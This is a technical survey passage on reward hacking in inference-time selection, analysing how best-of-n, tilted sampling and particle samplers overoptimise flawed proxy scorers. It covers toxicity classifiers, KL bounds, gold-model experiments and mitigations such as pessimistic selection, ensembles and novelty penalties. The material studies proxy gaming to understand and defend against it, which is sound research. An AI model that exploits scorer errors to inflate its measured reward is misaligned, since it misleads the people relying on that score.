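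### A classifier that is wrong about its top tenth

Suppose the true reward equals u for texts up to the 90th percentile of the proxy and is zero above it. The classifier ranks the lower nine-tenths perfectly, but its favourite tenth is worthless. The mean true reward under best-of-n is the integral of u · n · uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 0.9:

n/(n + 1) · 0.9ⁿ⁺¹

| n | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL, nats | Winner in the top tenth |
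|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.486 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.492 | 0.43 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.472 | 0.64 | 34% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.344 | 1.20 | 57% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.157 | 1.84 | 81% |

The proxy reward keeps rising with n, but the true reward peaks at n = 3 and from n = 7 onward is lower than with no selection, which is reward hacking in the strict sense.

This classifier would look fairly good on an ordinary test. Given two random texts from the base model, it ranks them correctly 81% of the time and wrongly 18%, and in the remaining 1% both texts are worthless. The 81% is higher than the 63% to 77% agreement between people in the preference studies mentioned earlier.

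A smaller defect postpones the decline. If only the top 1% is worthless, the true reward peaks at 0.814 at n = 9 and n = 10, and doesn't fall below the unselected level until n = 69. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general bound. If two classifiers differ only in the true reward of their top share δ of texts, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the reward. A defect in the top 0.1% can therefore change the result by at most 1% of the range at n = 10, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000.

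Because of the same bound, testing a classifier with batches of up to 100 texts reveals little about the 0.1% of texts it scores highest. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of texts sampled.

### How often the curve can turn

The example has one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem according to which more than one turning point is impossible. They consider a family of samplers with a single strength setting, such as n, and replace proxy scores by percentiles so that the base model's scores are uniform. They then assume three things:

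- Strengthening the setting shifts probability upward in a strict sense. The ratio of the stronger sampler's density to the weaker one's must increase all the way from u = 0 to u = 1.
- The rate at which the log-density changes with the setting must also increase with u. For best-of-n, this rate is 1/n + log u, which does.
- The true reward is bounded and never negative. Any bounded reward can satisfy this after one adds a constant.

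By the theorem, the mean true reward then either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It can therefore improve steadily, decline from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise (which the paper calls "reward grokking"). The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but only one of the four cases is the rise and fall that people usually mean by reward hacking. Because the true reward can also improve steadily, the theorem doesn't imply that every proxy gets hacked, even taken at face value.

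As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose the true reward is 1 for texts between the 30th and 50th percentiles and between the 95th and 97th, and 0 for all others. The mean under best-of-n is

(0.5ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ) + (0.97ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ)

which is 0.22 at n = 1, 0.11 at n = 5, 0.19 at n = 25 and 0.04 at n = 100. It falls, rises and falls again, so it has two turning points, although every assumption holds. The trouble lies in one step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues use a classical result on how often an average can change sign as a setting varies, but that result requires the averaged function to stay fixed. Theirs changes with the setting.

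Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of texts at proxy percentile u. The curve of true reward against n can't have more turning points than Q. In the counterexample, Q goes up, down, up and down again, which is three turns, so the result allows two turns in the curve. If Q has a single peak, the curve has at most one, and a user who increases n can safely stop at the first decline. If Q never falls, the curve never falls either, so a noisy classifier is safe at any n if texts with higher scores are better on average, even among the highest-scoring texts.

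The effect of adding one more text explains this. When n increases by one, the mean true reward changes by the sum of all the rises and falls in Q, each weighted by uⁿ(1 − u). This weight peaks near u = n/(n + 1), so as n grows, the peak moves up the percentiles and passes the bends in Q one after another. The weighting can merge two bends but can't create a new one. In the top-tenth example, going from three texts to four adds 0.046 from the rising part of Q and subtracts 0.066 for the drop at u = 0.9, a net loss of 0.020.

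Khalaf and colleagues also offer a test that distinguishes the four cases by the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest proxy scores. It wrongly classifies the top-tenth example as steady improvement, because the slope there is positive at the bottom and zero at the top, where the reward is flat after dropping to zero. Telling the cases apart requires knowing the whole shape of Q, in particular whether it drops anywhere near the top. HedgeTune, their method for choosing n or λ, looks for a point where the true reward stops improving, so users should also check whether there is more than one such point.

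### What a very high score is evidence of

Whether Q drops near the top depends on how the classifier errs. Gui and colleagues analyse the case where the score is the true reward plus an independent error. A very high score can then come from a good text or a large error, and which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

In this example, a sampler is meant to raise toxicity. The true reward is 1 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text, and half of all texts are toxic. The table gives the probability that a text is toxic, given its score, for four kinds of error in the score. Student's t with two degrees of freedom is a bell-shaped distribution in which very large values are much more common than in the normal distribution.

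| Error in the score | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 74% | 65% | 52% |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 for harmless text, 1 for toxic | 67% | 1.5% | nearly 0% |

With normal errors, a text that scores 5 is almost certainly toxic, because an error of 5 is much rarer than an error of 4. With Laplace errors, each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor, about 2.7, so scores above 1 give no further evidence of toxicity and the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed errors such as Student's t, an error of 50 is almost as likely as one of 49, so a huge score is almost no evidence of toxicity, and the selected texts end up no more toxic than the base model's.

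Heavy tails alone therefore undo the gains from selection but don't make the result worse than random choice. In the bottom row, the result is worse than random choice even though all the errors are normally distributed, because scores are noisier on harmless text and the highest scores eventually come almost entirely from there. Something similar seems plausible for a toxicity classifier trained mainly on ordinary comments, since garbled or unusual text could get erratic scores and most of it is harmless. Whether a given classifier behaves this way has to be tested, because its overall accuracy isn't enough to tell.

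### Why a small KL divergence may not protect

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that limiting the KL divergence from the base model can fail as a safeguard when the reward errors have heavy tails. This common safeguard assumes that text close to the base model's can't be very bad. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies (ways of generating text) reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward despite a KL penalty, while their true reward is no higher than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They study fine-tuning with human feedback, but their argument is about the output distribution, regardless of how it is produced.

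When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can greatly raise its average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base model stays small. Suppose the chance that a text's error exceeds t is 1/t². A policy copies the base model 99.9% of the time. The rest of the time it writes one of the texts whose error exceeds a million, which the base model does once in a trillion. Its average proxy reward rises by about 1,000 or more. Its KL divergence is about 0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²), minus a small correction, or 0.02 nats, which is about a tenth of the divergence of best-of-2. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same policy would have a divergence of nearly 1,000 nats, and a KL penalty would rule it out. Kwa and colleagues find that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true reward.

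This result has limited implications for toxicity steering. The policy in the calculation does little damage because 99.9% of its text is unchanged. If the true reward is bounded, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to √(KL/2) times its range, or 10% of the range at 0.02 nats. A sampler that draws a few thousand texts would almost certainly not encounter a one-in-a-trillion error, though a method that optimises the text directly might. Still, a high proxy reward and a small divergence are not enough to show that the true reward has improved.

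The result also requires a proxy reward with no upper limit. A classifier's probability can't exceed 1 and its logarithm can't exceed 0, so a reward of log p(toxic | x) doesn't meet this requirement. The sign-flipped version sometimes used for detoxification, −log p(toxic | x), does meet it, as does the classifier's raw logit. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring token sequences to measure the tails of actual reward models, and their results were consistent with light tails. They caution that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere.

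### Coverage and the cost of a large n

The analysis by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, only their average size. Let ε² be the classifier's mean squared error on the base model's own texts. Let π* be the distribution one would like to sample from, and let R be the largest possible reward. Coverage measures how rare the desired texts are under the base model p:

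C = the average of π*(x) / p(x) over texts x drawn from π*

If 3 in 1,000 of the base model's texts are toxic, C is 1/0.003, or about 333, when π* consists of the toxic texts, and about 1.003 when it consists of the non-toxic ones.

Once n is somewhat larger than C, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n ε²)

The first term is the risk that the batch contains no good text, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from the classifier's errors, and it grows with n because best-of-n can make any text up to n times as likely as it was under the base model, including the texts where the classifier is most wrong. In the earlier example, the classifier overrates one text in 10,000. If it scores that text as 1 instead of 0 and is otherwise perfect, its mean squared error is only 0.0001, but at n = 10,000 the second term reaches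 1, which is the whole range of the reward.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow with n in the worst case, even with good coverage. For any n and any sufficiently small ε, some combination of base model, classifier and true reward makes best-of-n lose about √(n ε²), up to logarithmic factors. So a small ε alone doesn't guarantee a small loss when n is unrestricted. The result doesn't imply that a particular classifier will fail, since its errors may be on texts that best-of-n never picks.

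With the best choice of n, the guaranteed loss of best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3). Some other methods achieve a loss proportional to ε, which no method can improve on in general. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two losses are 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-n matches the better rate when the ratio π*(x)/p(x) is bounded for every text instead of only on average. This is the case when the true reward is a yes-or-no label, such as toxic or not, and π* is the base model's distribution restricted to texts with the desired label, because the ratio is the same for all those texts. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then close to the best that the classifier's error allows.

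The analysis suggests that raising toxicity exposes a classifier's mistakes more than lowering it does, at least when the base model is rarely toxic. If 3 in 1,000 of the model's texts are toxic, best-of-n sampling needs an n in the hundreds to raise toxicity. A classifier that scores 3 harmless texts in 1,000 as highly as the toxic ones still classifies 99.7% of texts correctly, yet about half of the texts that best-of-1,000 returns will be harmless. Lowering toxicity takes only a handful of samples. Even if the classifier gave its best scores to all the toxic texts, a batch of five would contain one only 1.5% of the time. The two tasks differ less on prompts that often produce toxic output.

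Sampling from the tilted distribution has the same problem. Best-of-n multiplies a text's probability by at most n, whereas the tilt can multiply it by nearly exp(λR) when rewards run from 0 to R, or about 22,000 when λ is 10 and R is 1. Huang and colleagues note that the tilted distribution can also miss the optimal error rate no matter how λ is chosen. They propose a pessimistic selection rule whose guarantee doesn't deteriorate as n grows.

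### Two places for a particle sampler to be wrong

In a particle sampler, errors in scoring unfinished texts have very different consequences from errors in scoring finished ones.

In the earlier example, half of the base model's replies open with "Honestly", and 10% of those end cleanly. The other half open with "Thanks", and 90% of those end cleanly. If the intermediate reward has this backwards, predicting 90% for "Honestly" and 10% for "Thanks", about 90% of the particles begin with "Honestly" after the first resampling. But the final weights divide by the same wrong predictions, so a clean reply that begins with "Thanks" counts nine times as much as a clean one that begins with "Honestly". With many particles, the weighted shares come out at the correct 10% for "Honestly" and 90% for "Thanks".

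The sampler needs more particles to make up for the bad prediction. If it has four, two with each opening, the bad prediction eliminates both "Thanks" particles 66% of the time, and the final weights then cannot correct the error. With 100 particles, the sampler almost never loses every "Thanks" particle.

Now suppose the intermediate predictions are fine but the final classifier misses one curse word, which appears in half of all "Honestly" replies. The classifier then passes 60% of "Honestly" replies instead of 10%. A third of everything it passes contains the curse word, and adding particles only brings the sampler's output closer to that same share.

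In practice the two errors often come from the same classifier. A classifier that overrates a certain kind of sentence will do so both halfway through generation and at the end, so the final weights can't correct the bias.

### More particles and larger n

As n grows, best-of-n keeps moving toward the highest-scoring text, and in the top-tenth example the true reward of its output approaches zero. A correctly weighted particle sampler with a fixed λ instead converges to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows.

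In the same example, with the percentile u as the reward, the exact tilted distribution has a mean true reward of 0.46 at λ = 2.6, close to its maximum, and 0.29 at λ = 10. Unlimited computation at λ = 10 therefore does about as much harm as best-of-10. How low the true reward can fall depends on λ, not on the number of particles.

This protection is weaker for samplers with only four or eight particles, because they are usually still far from the target distribution. With one particle, the sampler draws from the base model, where the true reward is 0.405. If it draws N complete texts and picks one in proportion to exp(10u), adding texts raises the true reward at first and then lowers it toward a limit of 0.29. An experimenter who increases N at a fixed λ could therefore see the true reward rise and fall as it does with best-of-n, except that the fall stops at that limit.

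The floor no longer holds if the sampler returns the highest-scoring particle. With eight independent draws from the distribution at λ = 2.6, the top-scoring draw would come from the worthless tenth about 90% of the time, and the mean true reward would drop from 0.46 to below 0.1. The drop would be smaller for particles that share ancestors, but the choice of which particle to return can matter as much as λ.

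### Guarantees for approximate intermediate rewards

A poor intermediate reward only reduces efficiency, and two papers from 2026 give conditions under which the loss stays manageable. Both take the final reward as given, so they bound the distance to the distribution that the classifier defines, without assessing whether the classifier is right.

In *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee for SMC rests on two quantities. One is a bound A on how much more likely the target distribution makes any next step than the base model does. The other is a bound D on the χ² divergence between the ideal distribution over prefixes and the one that the intermediate reward implies. The χ² divergence is the average ratio between the two, minus one, so it is zero when the forecasts are perfect. With H steps and N particles, the sampler's output differs from the target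 by at most

√( H² · A · (D + 1) / N )

in total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of texts. The error falls as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many particles.

Steering strength affects the bound through A. Suppose one next token, with probability 0.1, leads only to endings that score 0.9, while all other endings score 0.45. At λ = 1, the target makes that token 1.8 times as likely as the base model does. At λ = 10, the ratio is 9.9, so the bound requires more than five times as many particles. Using a good forecast to choose tokens reduces the number of particles needed, which is consistent with the large reductions that Zhao and colleagues found with learned proposals.

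The bound is far too loose to predict results in typical experiments. With 50 steps and eight particles, it is at least 17 even under ideal conditions, while total variation never exceeds 1. It does show how the number of particles needed grows with length, coverage and forecast error. Some of that growth is real. Even with perfect forecasts, standard SMC needs a number of particles that grows at least with the square root of H, because it resamples unnecessarily. Golowich and colleagues give a modified version that accepts or rejects each extension and can work with a single particle when forecasts are perfect.

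The χ² divergence can be infinite if the forecasts are far too low for a few good prefixes. Golowich and colleagues have a second theorem for this case, which allows arbitrarily bad forecasts on a small share of the target and adds that share to the error. They expect their framework to cover diffusion models too, but they didn't study any.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, use a more local measure of forecast quality, the Bellman error, which is how far the forecasts depart from the one-step averaging rule that the ideal twist F obeys. They prove that the computation SMC needs grows only polynomially in the number of steps T in the text if the Bellman error is at most of order 1/T. Without intermediate rewards, or with poor ones, it can grow exponentially.

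The threshold of 1/T reflects how relative errors multiply across steps. An error of 1% at each of 100 steps can compound to a factor of 2.7, whereas an error of 10% at each step can compound to a factor of almost 14,000. Longer texts therefore need more accurate forecasts at every step. This is consistent with the lower steering rates that Yadala Chanchu and colleagues measured on longer passages, though their experiment didn't measure Bellman error.

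Zhu and Lu also assume that the intermediate reward never changes by more than a factor L in one step, up or down, and their bound for standard SMC grows with L⁶. Toxicity scores can easily make L very large. A single slur may raise a classifier's estimate from 0.001 to 0.9, a factor of 900, and λ = 10 raises that factor to the tenth power. For the guarantee of Golowich and colleagues, only upward jumps in the ideal forecast matter, so a sudden drop in a prefix's prospects does not weaken it.

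Both papers help explain why methods that guide a single text are limited. Zhu and Lu prove that a single guided particle can't get arbitrarily close to the target unless the intermediate reward is perfect, because there are no other particles to compare it with and nothing corrects its early choices. Adding a Metropolis–Hastings step removes this limit.

Getting closer to the target doesn't necessarily produce better answers. Golowich and colleagues confirmed on an artificial task that coverage and forecast quality predict how far SMC is from its target. But on mathematics problems, where they could check the answers, forecasts that were further from ideal often accompanied higher accuracy. They leave the reason as an open question.

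## Experiments with a stand-in for the true reward

The mathematical results depend on how good the highest-scoring texts really are. Measuring this for a real scorer would take a great many human judgements, because researchers would need enough labelled texts at each value of n or λ to detect a small change in quality. Several groups have therefore used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. This model can score every text at every setting, so researchers can strengthen selection step by step and see where the large model's score starts to fall.

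### A large reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for these experiments. Its "gold" model was a six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. A base model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score was labeled better. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the answers it selected.

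The average gold score rose with n and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, which for best-of-n depends only on n. The gain over the base model followed

gain in gold score = d · (a − b · d)

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the fit at large n was a real prediction.

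By this formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at n = 100, best-of-1,000 keeps 92% of the peak gain and best-of-10,000 keeps 74%. The gain would disappear only at about five million texts, far outside the tested range. In the earlier example with a worthless top tenth, it had disappeared by n = 7. An experiment that tries only a few values of n could easily miss a decline as slow as the fitted one.

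The downturn also rules out independent, normally distributed errors, because the gold score would keep rising if the errors were of that kind. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have some other distribution or the proxies go wrong in another way.

A larger base model did not make the proxies harder to exploit. The six-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because its answers were better to begin with. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is relevant to toxicity steering, where the tests with two classifiers used only small models.

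Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model against the proxies with PPO. PPO took much more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly different methods have exploited a reward model, though it works well for comparing settings of one method.

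Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably change the gold score at that divergence. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. The penalty coefficient corresponds to 1/λ in the tilted distribution, so the finding suggests that a smaller λ helps by keeping the text closer to the base model and does not improve selection at a given distance.

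### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found that proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helped, but they found no simple formula for how much. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for such a formula with larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A base model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and they paired these answers into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

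For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold gain at any n they tried. This peak was close to linear in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted these proxies slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The two functions have nearly the same shape over this range. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The results therefore support steeply diminishing returns much more strongly than they support this exact formula.

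In the theory behind the formula, the attainable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support at most 2.3 more nats of divergence, or about ten times as many texts for best-of-n. The experiment tested the height of the peak, which Aouad and colleagues found using the gold scores, so this rule for choosing n rests mainly on the theory.

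They also tested labels that were less certain when two answers had similar gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels, and the peak still followed the same trend, though less closely. They got nearly the same results when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation to the tilted distribution, weighting each of the 8,192 answers to a prompt by exp(λr). This test is the closest to particle sampling because a correctly weighted particle sampler targets the same distribution.

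### Errors by design and errors from training

Khalaf and colleagues began with a proxy whose errors they controlled. A small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true reward. The proxy used the same scores, except that the researchers reversed their order among the best 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, so that better summaries within that group scored lower.

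This defect is fairly mild. As they define the proxy, the summary it scores highest is the worst in the reversed group, which is still better than 80% to 95% of what the base model writes. They measured how often the selected summary's true reward beat a random summary's by at least 10%. This rate rose with n and then fell, and the decline was larger when more of the top was reversed. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ did about 10% better than plain best-of-n from roughly n = 50. The experiment shows that errors confined to the highest scores can be enough to cause reward hacking, but it doesn't show that real reward models make such errors.

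In the second experiment, the errors came from training. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with or without 25% random label noise, and repeated each combination with four random seeds. They used the proxies to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

Reward hacking sometimes appeared even with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy labels and more apparent with less training data. For some proxies, the gold score fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all. For others, the score fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n.

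With positive constants, the formula of Gao and colleagues allows only a rise followed by a fall, so it can't describe all these proxies. A user who sees only the proxy score can't tell the cases apart, because best-of-n raises that score in every case. The late rises also call for some caution, because only about 13 of the 12,600 answers to each prompt lie in its top 0.1%, and results for n in the thousands depend on that handful of texts.

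### Selecting less greedily

Soft best-of-n draws n texts and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λr), where r is a text's proxy reward. Suppose four texts have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. At λ = 5, their chances are 56%, 34%, 8% and 2%. At λ = 20, the first text has an 88% chance and the second 12%. At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

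The method requires no more generation or scoring than best-of-n, but it adds a second setting, λ. When Khalaf and colleagues chose λ well in the experiment with trained proxies, the gold score rose to best-of-n's highest level and then stayed almost flat as n grew. This fits the earlier analysis, in which drawing more texts at a fixed λ brings the output closer to the tilted distribution but not past it. However, they needed the gold scores to choose a good λ.

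Best-of-Poisson has only one setting, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many texts and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. On average, it generates μ + 1 texts. Khalaf and colleagues compared it with the tilted distribution at the same average proxy reward, using percentiles as the reward. The two distributions' KL divergences from the base model differed by at most 0.007 nats.

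Best-of-Poisson can therefore stand in for the tilted distribution with little compute. But because it uses only the ranking of the texts, it approximates a tilt by percentile, not by the log-probability rewards common in toxicity experiments. It also doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiment with reversed scores, the true reward fell at large μ, as it did at large n.

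### Tuning with a calibration set

To choose n, μ or λ, HedgeTune needs a calibration set of texts with both proxy and true scores. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, estimates how the mean true reward changes with the setting, and searches for the value where that change is zero. For best-of-n, it solves

Σ r_true(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ = 0

where the sum runs over evenly spaced percentiles. The factor in brackets is positive for texts that a larger n would make more likely to win and negative for the rest. At n = 3, the dividing line is the 72nd percentile. In the example with a worthless top tenth, the solution is n = 2.6, which rounds to the correct answer of 3.

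Once the scores exist, the calculation needs little compute and adds no work during generation. Obtaining the true scores takes the most resources. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model judge that is too slow for routine use but practical for a single calibration. When true scores are unavailable but preference data exist, they suggest an ordinary search over settings. They also found the calculation numerically unstable for soft best-of-n, which has no simple formula for its output distribution.

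A calibration set drawn at random contains few texts with high proxy scores, which are the ones that matter most. In best-of-100, the selected text comes from the top 1% of proxy scores 63% of the time, but a random sample of 1,000 texts has only about ten from that range. Labeling extra high-scoring texts and correcting for the oversampling would be more efficient. The best setting may also change with the prompts or the base model, in which case the user has to calibrate again.

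### Pessimism about high scores

In the tilted distribution, a text's weight grows exponentially with its score, so overrated texts can gain a great deal of probability. InferenceTimePessimism, from Huang and colleagues, uses a weight that grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a cutoff c:

w(x) = max( 0, (r(x) − c) / β )

The target distribution is p(x) · w(x). A smaller β means stronger selection, and c is set so that the weights average to one under the base model. If the rewards are percentiles and β = 0.02, then c is 0.8 and the largest weight is 10. The method then never returns a text from the bottom 80% and makes no text more than ten times as likely as the base model does.

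The algorithm draws N texts and uses their scores to find c. It then goes through a batch of texts, accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and returns the first one it accepts. At β = 0.02, it accepts about one text in ten. The number of draws it needs grows roughly as 1/β, whereas the number needed for exact rejection sampling from the tilted distribution can grow exponentially with λ. More draws bring the output closer to the target for the chosen β but do not strengthen the selection.

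The table gives a rough comparison of these methods on the example with a worthless top tenth. It shows each method's mean true reward at about its best setting, with percentiles as the proxy reward.

| Method | Setting | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | | 0.41 |
| Tilted distribution | λ = 2.6 | 0.46 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 2.9 texts on average | 0.47 |
| Best-of-n | n = 3 | 0.49 |
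| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.25 | 0.51 |

The tilted distribution ranks last among the selection methods even though it gives the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence. A different kind of error in the proxy could change this order. In these experiments, a bad setting does more harm than the choice of method. At β = 0.02, InferenceTimePessimism gives a mean true reward of 0.22, well below the mean without selection, and drawing more texts would not raise it.

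Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions and used the correctness of the answer as the true reward. They therefore did not have to rely on a gold model, which may itself be wrong. The table shows results for one base model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to the base model, in per cent, with margins of about one.

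| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

InferenceTimePessimism clearly improved on best-of-n only with the weakest reward model, where it prevented a loss but achieved almost no gain. Many differences in the wider results were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. With OASST, best-of-n had improved accuracy at smaller n before it started to do harm. The main practical advantage of InferenceTimePessimism is that a user who has found a good β can increase the number of draws without tuning again.

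### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each text with several reward models, and disagreement among them is a warning. Two cautious rules are to use the lowest score or to use the average minus a penalty for the spread. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation, though Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles don't eliminate it.

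Scoring each text with five reward models of equal size takes about five times as much computation as scoring it with one, and all five need training. The language model doesn't have to generate any more text. When the toxicity classifier is small and the language model is large, the extra scoring may add little computation, but particle samplers that use many trial completions call the classifier much more often.

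The benefit depends on how independent the models' errors are. Suppose each of five classifiers overrates 1 harmless text in 100. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same text once in ten billion texts. If half of each classifier's errors are common to all five, this happens once in 200 texts. Classifiers trained on the same labelled comments probably share many errors, so using different random seeds alone may not help much.

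The right way to combine the scores also depends on whether the sampler is raising or lowering toxicity. To raise toxicity cautiously, it should use the lowest toxicity score in the ensemble, so that a text counts as toxic only when every classifier rates it toxic. To lower toxicity, it should use the highest score, so that one classifier is enough to flag a text.

### A penalty for unfamiliar text

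Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a second network to detect texts that are unusual for the reward model. They take the reward model's internal state at one layer as a target and train a small predictor to reproduce it on ordinary answers from the base model. The training needs prompts but no labels. The predictor should do well on familiar kinds of text and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a measure of how unusual a text is. The method, called caution, picks the text with the highest value of

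r(x) − η · (prediction error)²

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Each text needs two more network passes in addition to the reward model's own, and these can run in parallel. Yu and colleagues estimate that the penalty takes about as much computation as the reward score.

The experiments used a language model with three billion parameters and the OASST reward model. The three benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

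| Benchmark | Reward only, best n | Reward only, n = 512 | Reward and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty only, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline at large n. In Yu and colleagues' results, accuracy with the penalty peaked at 82.6% and fell 1.5 points by n = 512, although they describe it as rising throughout. Their reported 15.5% improvement over the reward model alone compares the 82.6% peak with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. With both measured at n = 512, the improvement is 13.4%.

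On the other two benchmarks, the sampler did best when it ignored the reward and chose the most familiar-looking answer. The penalty helped there because the reward model made the choices worse, and answers that resembled ordinary GSM8K answers were more often correct. Format may explain part of this. On one question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

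Accuracy also depended on which network the predictor was trained to reproduce. On GSM8K at n = 512, accuracy was at most 74.9% when the target was a random network, compared with 81.0% for caution, which used the reward model as the target. A more accurate predictor was not necessarily better, because it could also reproduce the reward model's internal state on unfamiliar text, which weakened the warning that the text was unfamiliar.

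### From preference models to toxicity classifiers

None of these five studies steered with a toxicity classifier or used a particle sampler. Yu and colleagues expect their method to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning. The pattern that seems most likely to transfer is that a score can keep improving after the quality it represents has stopped improving. The value of n or λ at which this happens depends on the scorer, the base model and the prompts, so a threshold from a preference experiment isn't a safe default for toxicity.

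Results from the experiments with gold models may be too optimistic, because the proxies were trained on text from the same kind of base model that they later steered. A toxicity classifier is usually trained on human comments, so even the base model's ordinary output may differ from the classifier's training data.

These experiments define the gold model's score as the true reward, but the gold model is also a language model trained on finite data, and it may share errors with its proxies. If both overrate long answers, best-of-n can select longer and longer answers without any fall in the gold score. Conversely, the gold score may fall because the gold model underrates unusual text that people would have liked. The experiments measure how a proxy departs from the gold model without measuring how the gold model departs from human judgement.

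In a toxicity version, the experimenter could label samples from the base model with a large classifier and train smaller classifiers on those labels. The experimenter would vary λ and the number of particles separately, because they have different effects in a correctly weighted sampler. The same classifier would score both unfinished passages and final texts, as in real use, so the experiment would include errors from scoring unfinished passages, which whole-text selection avoids.

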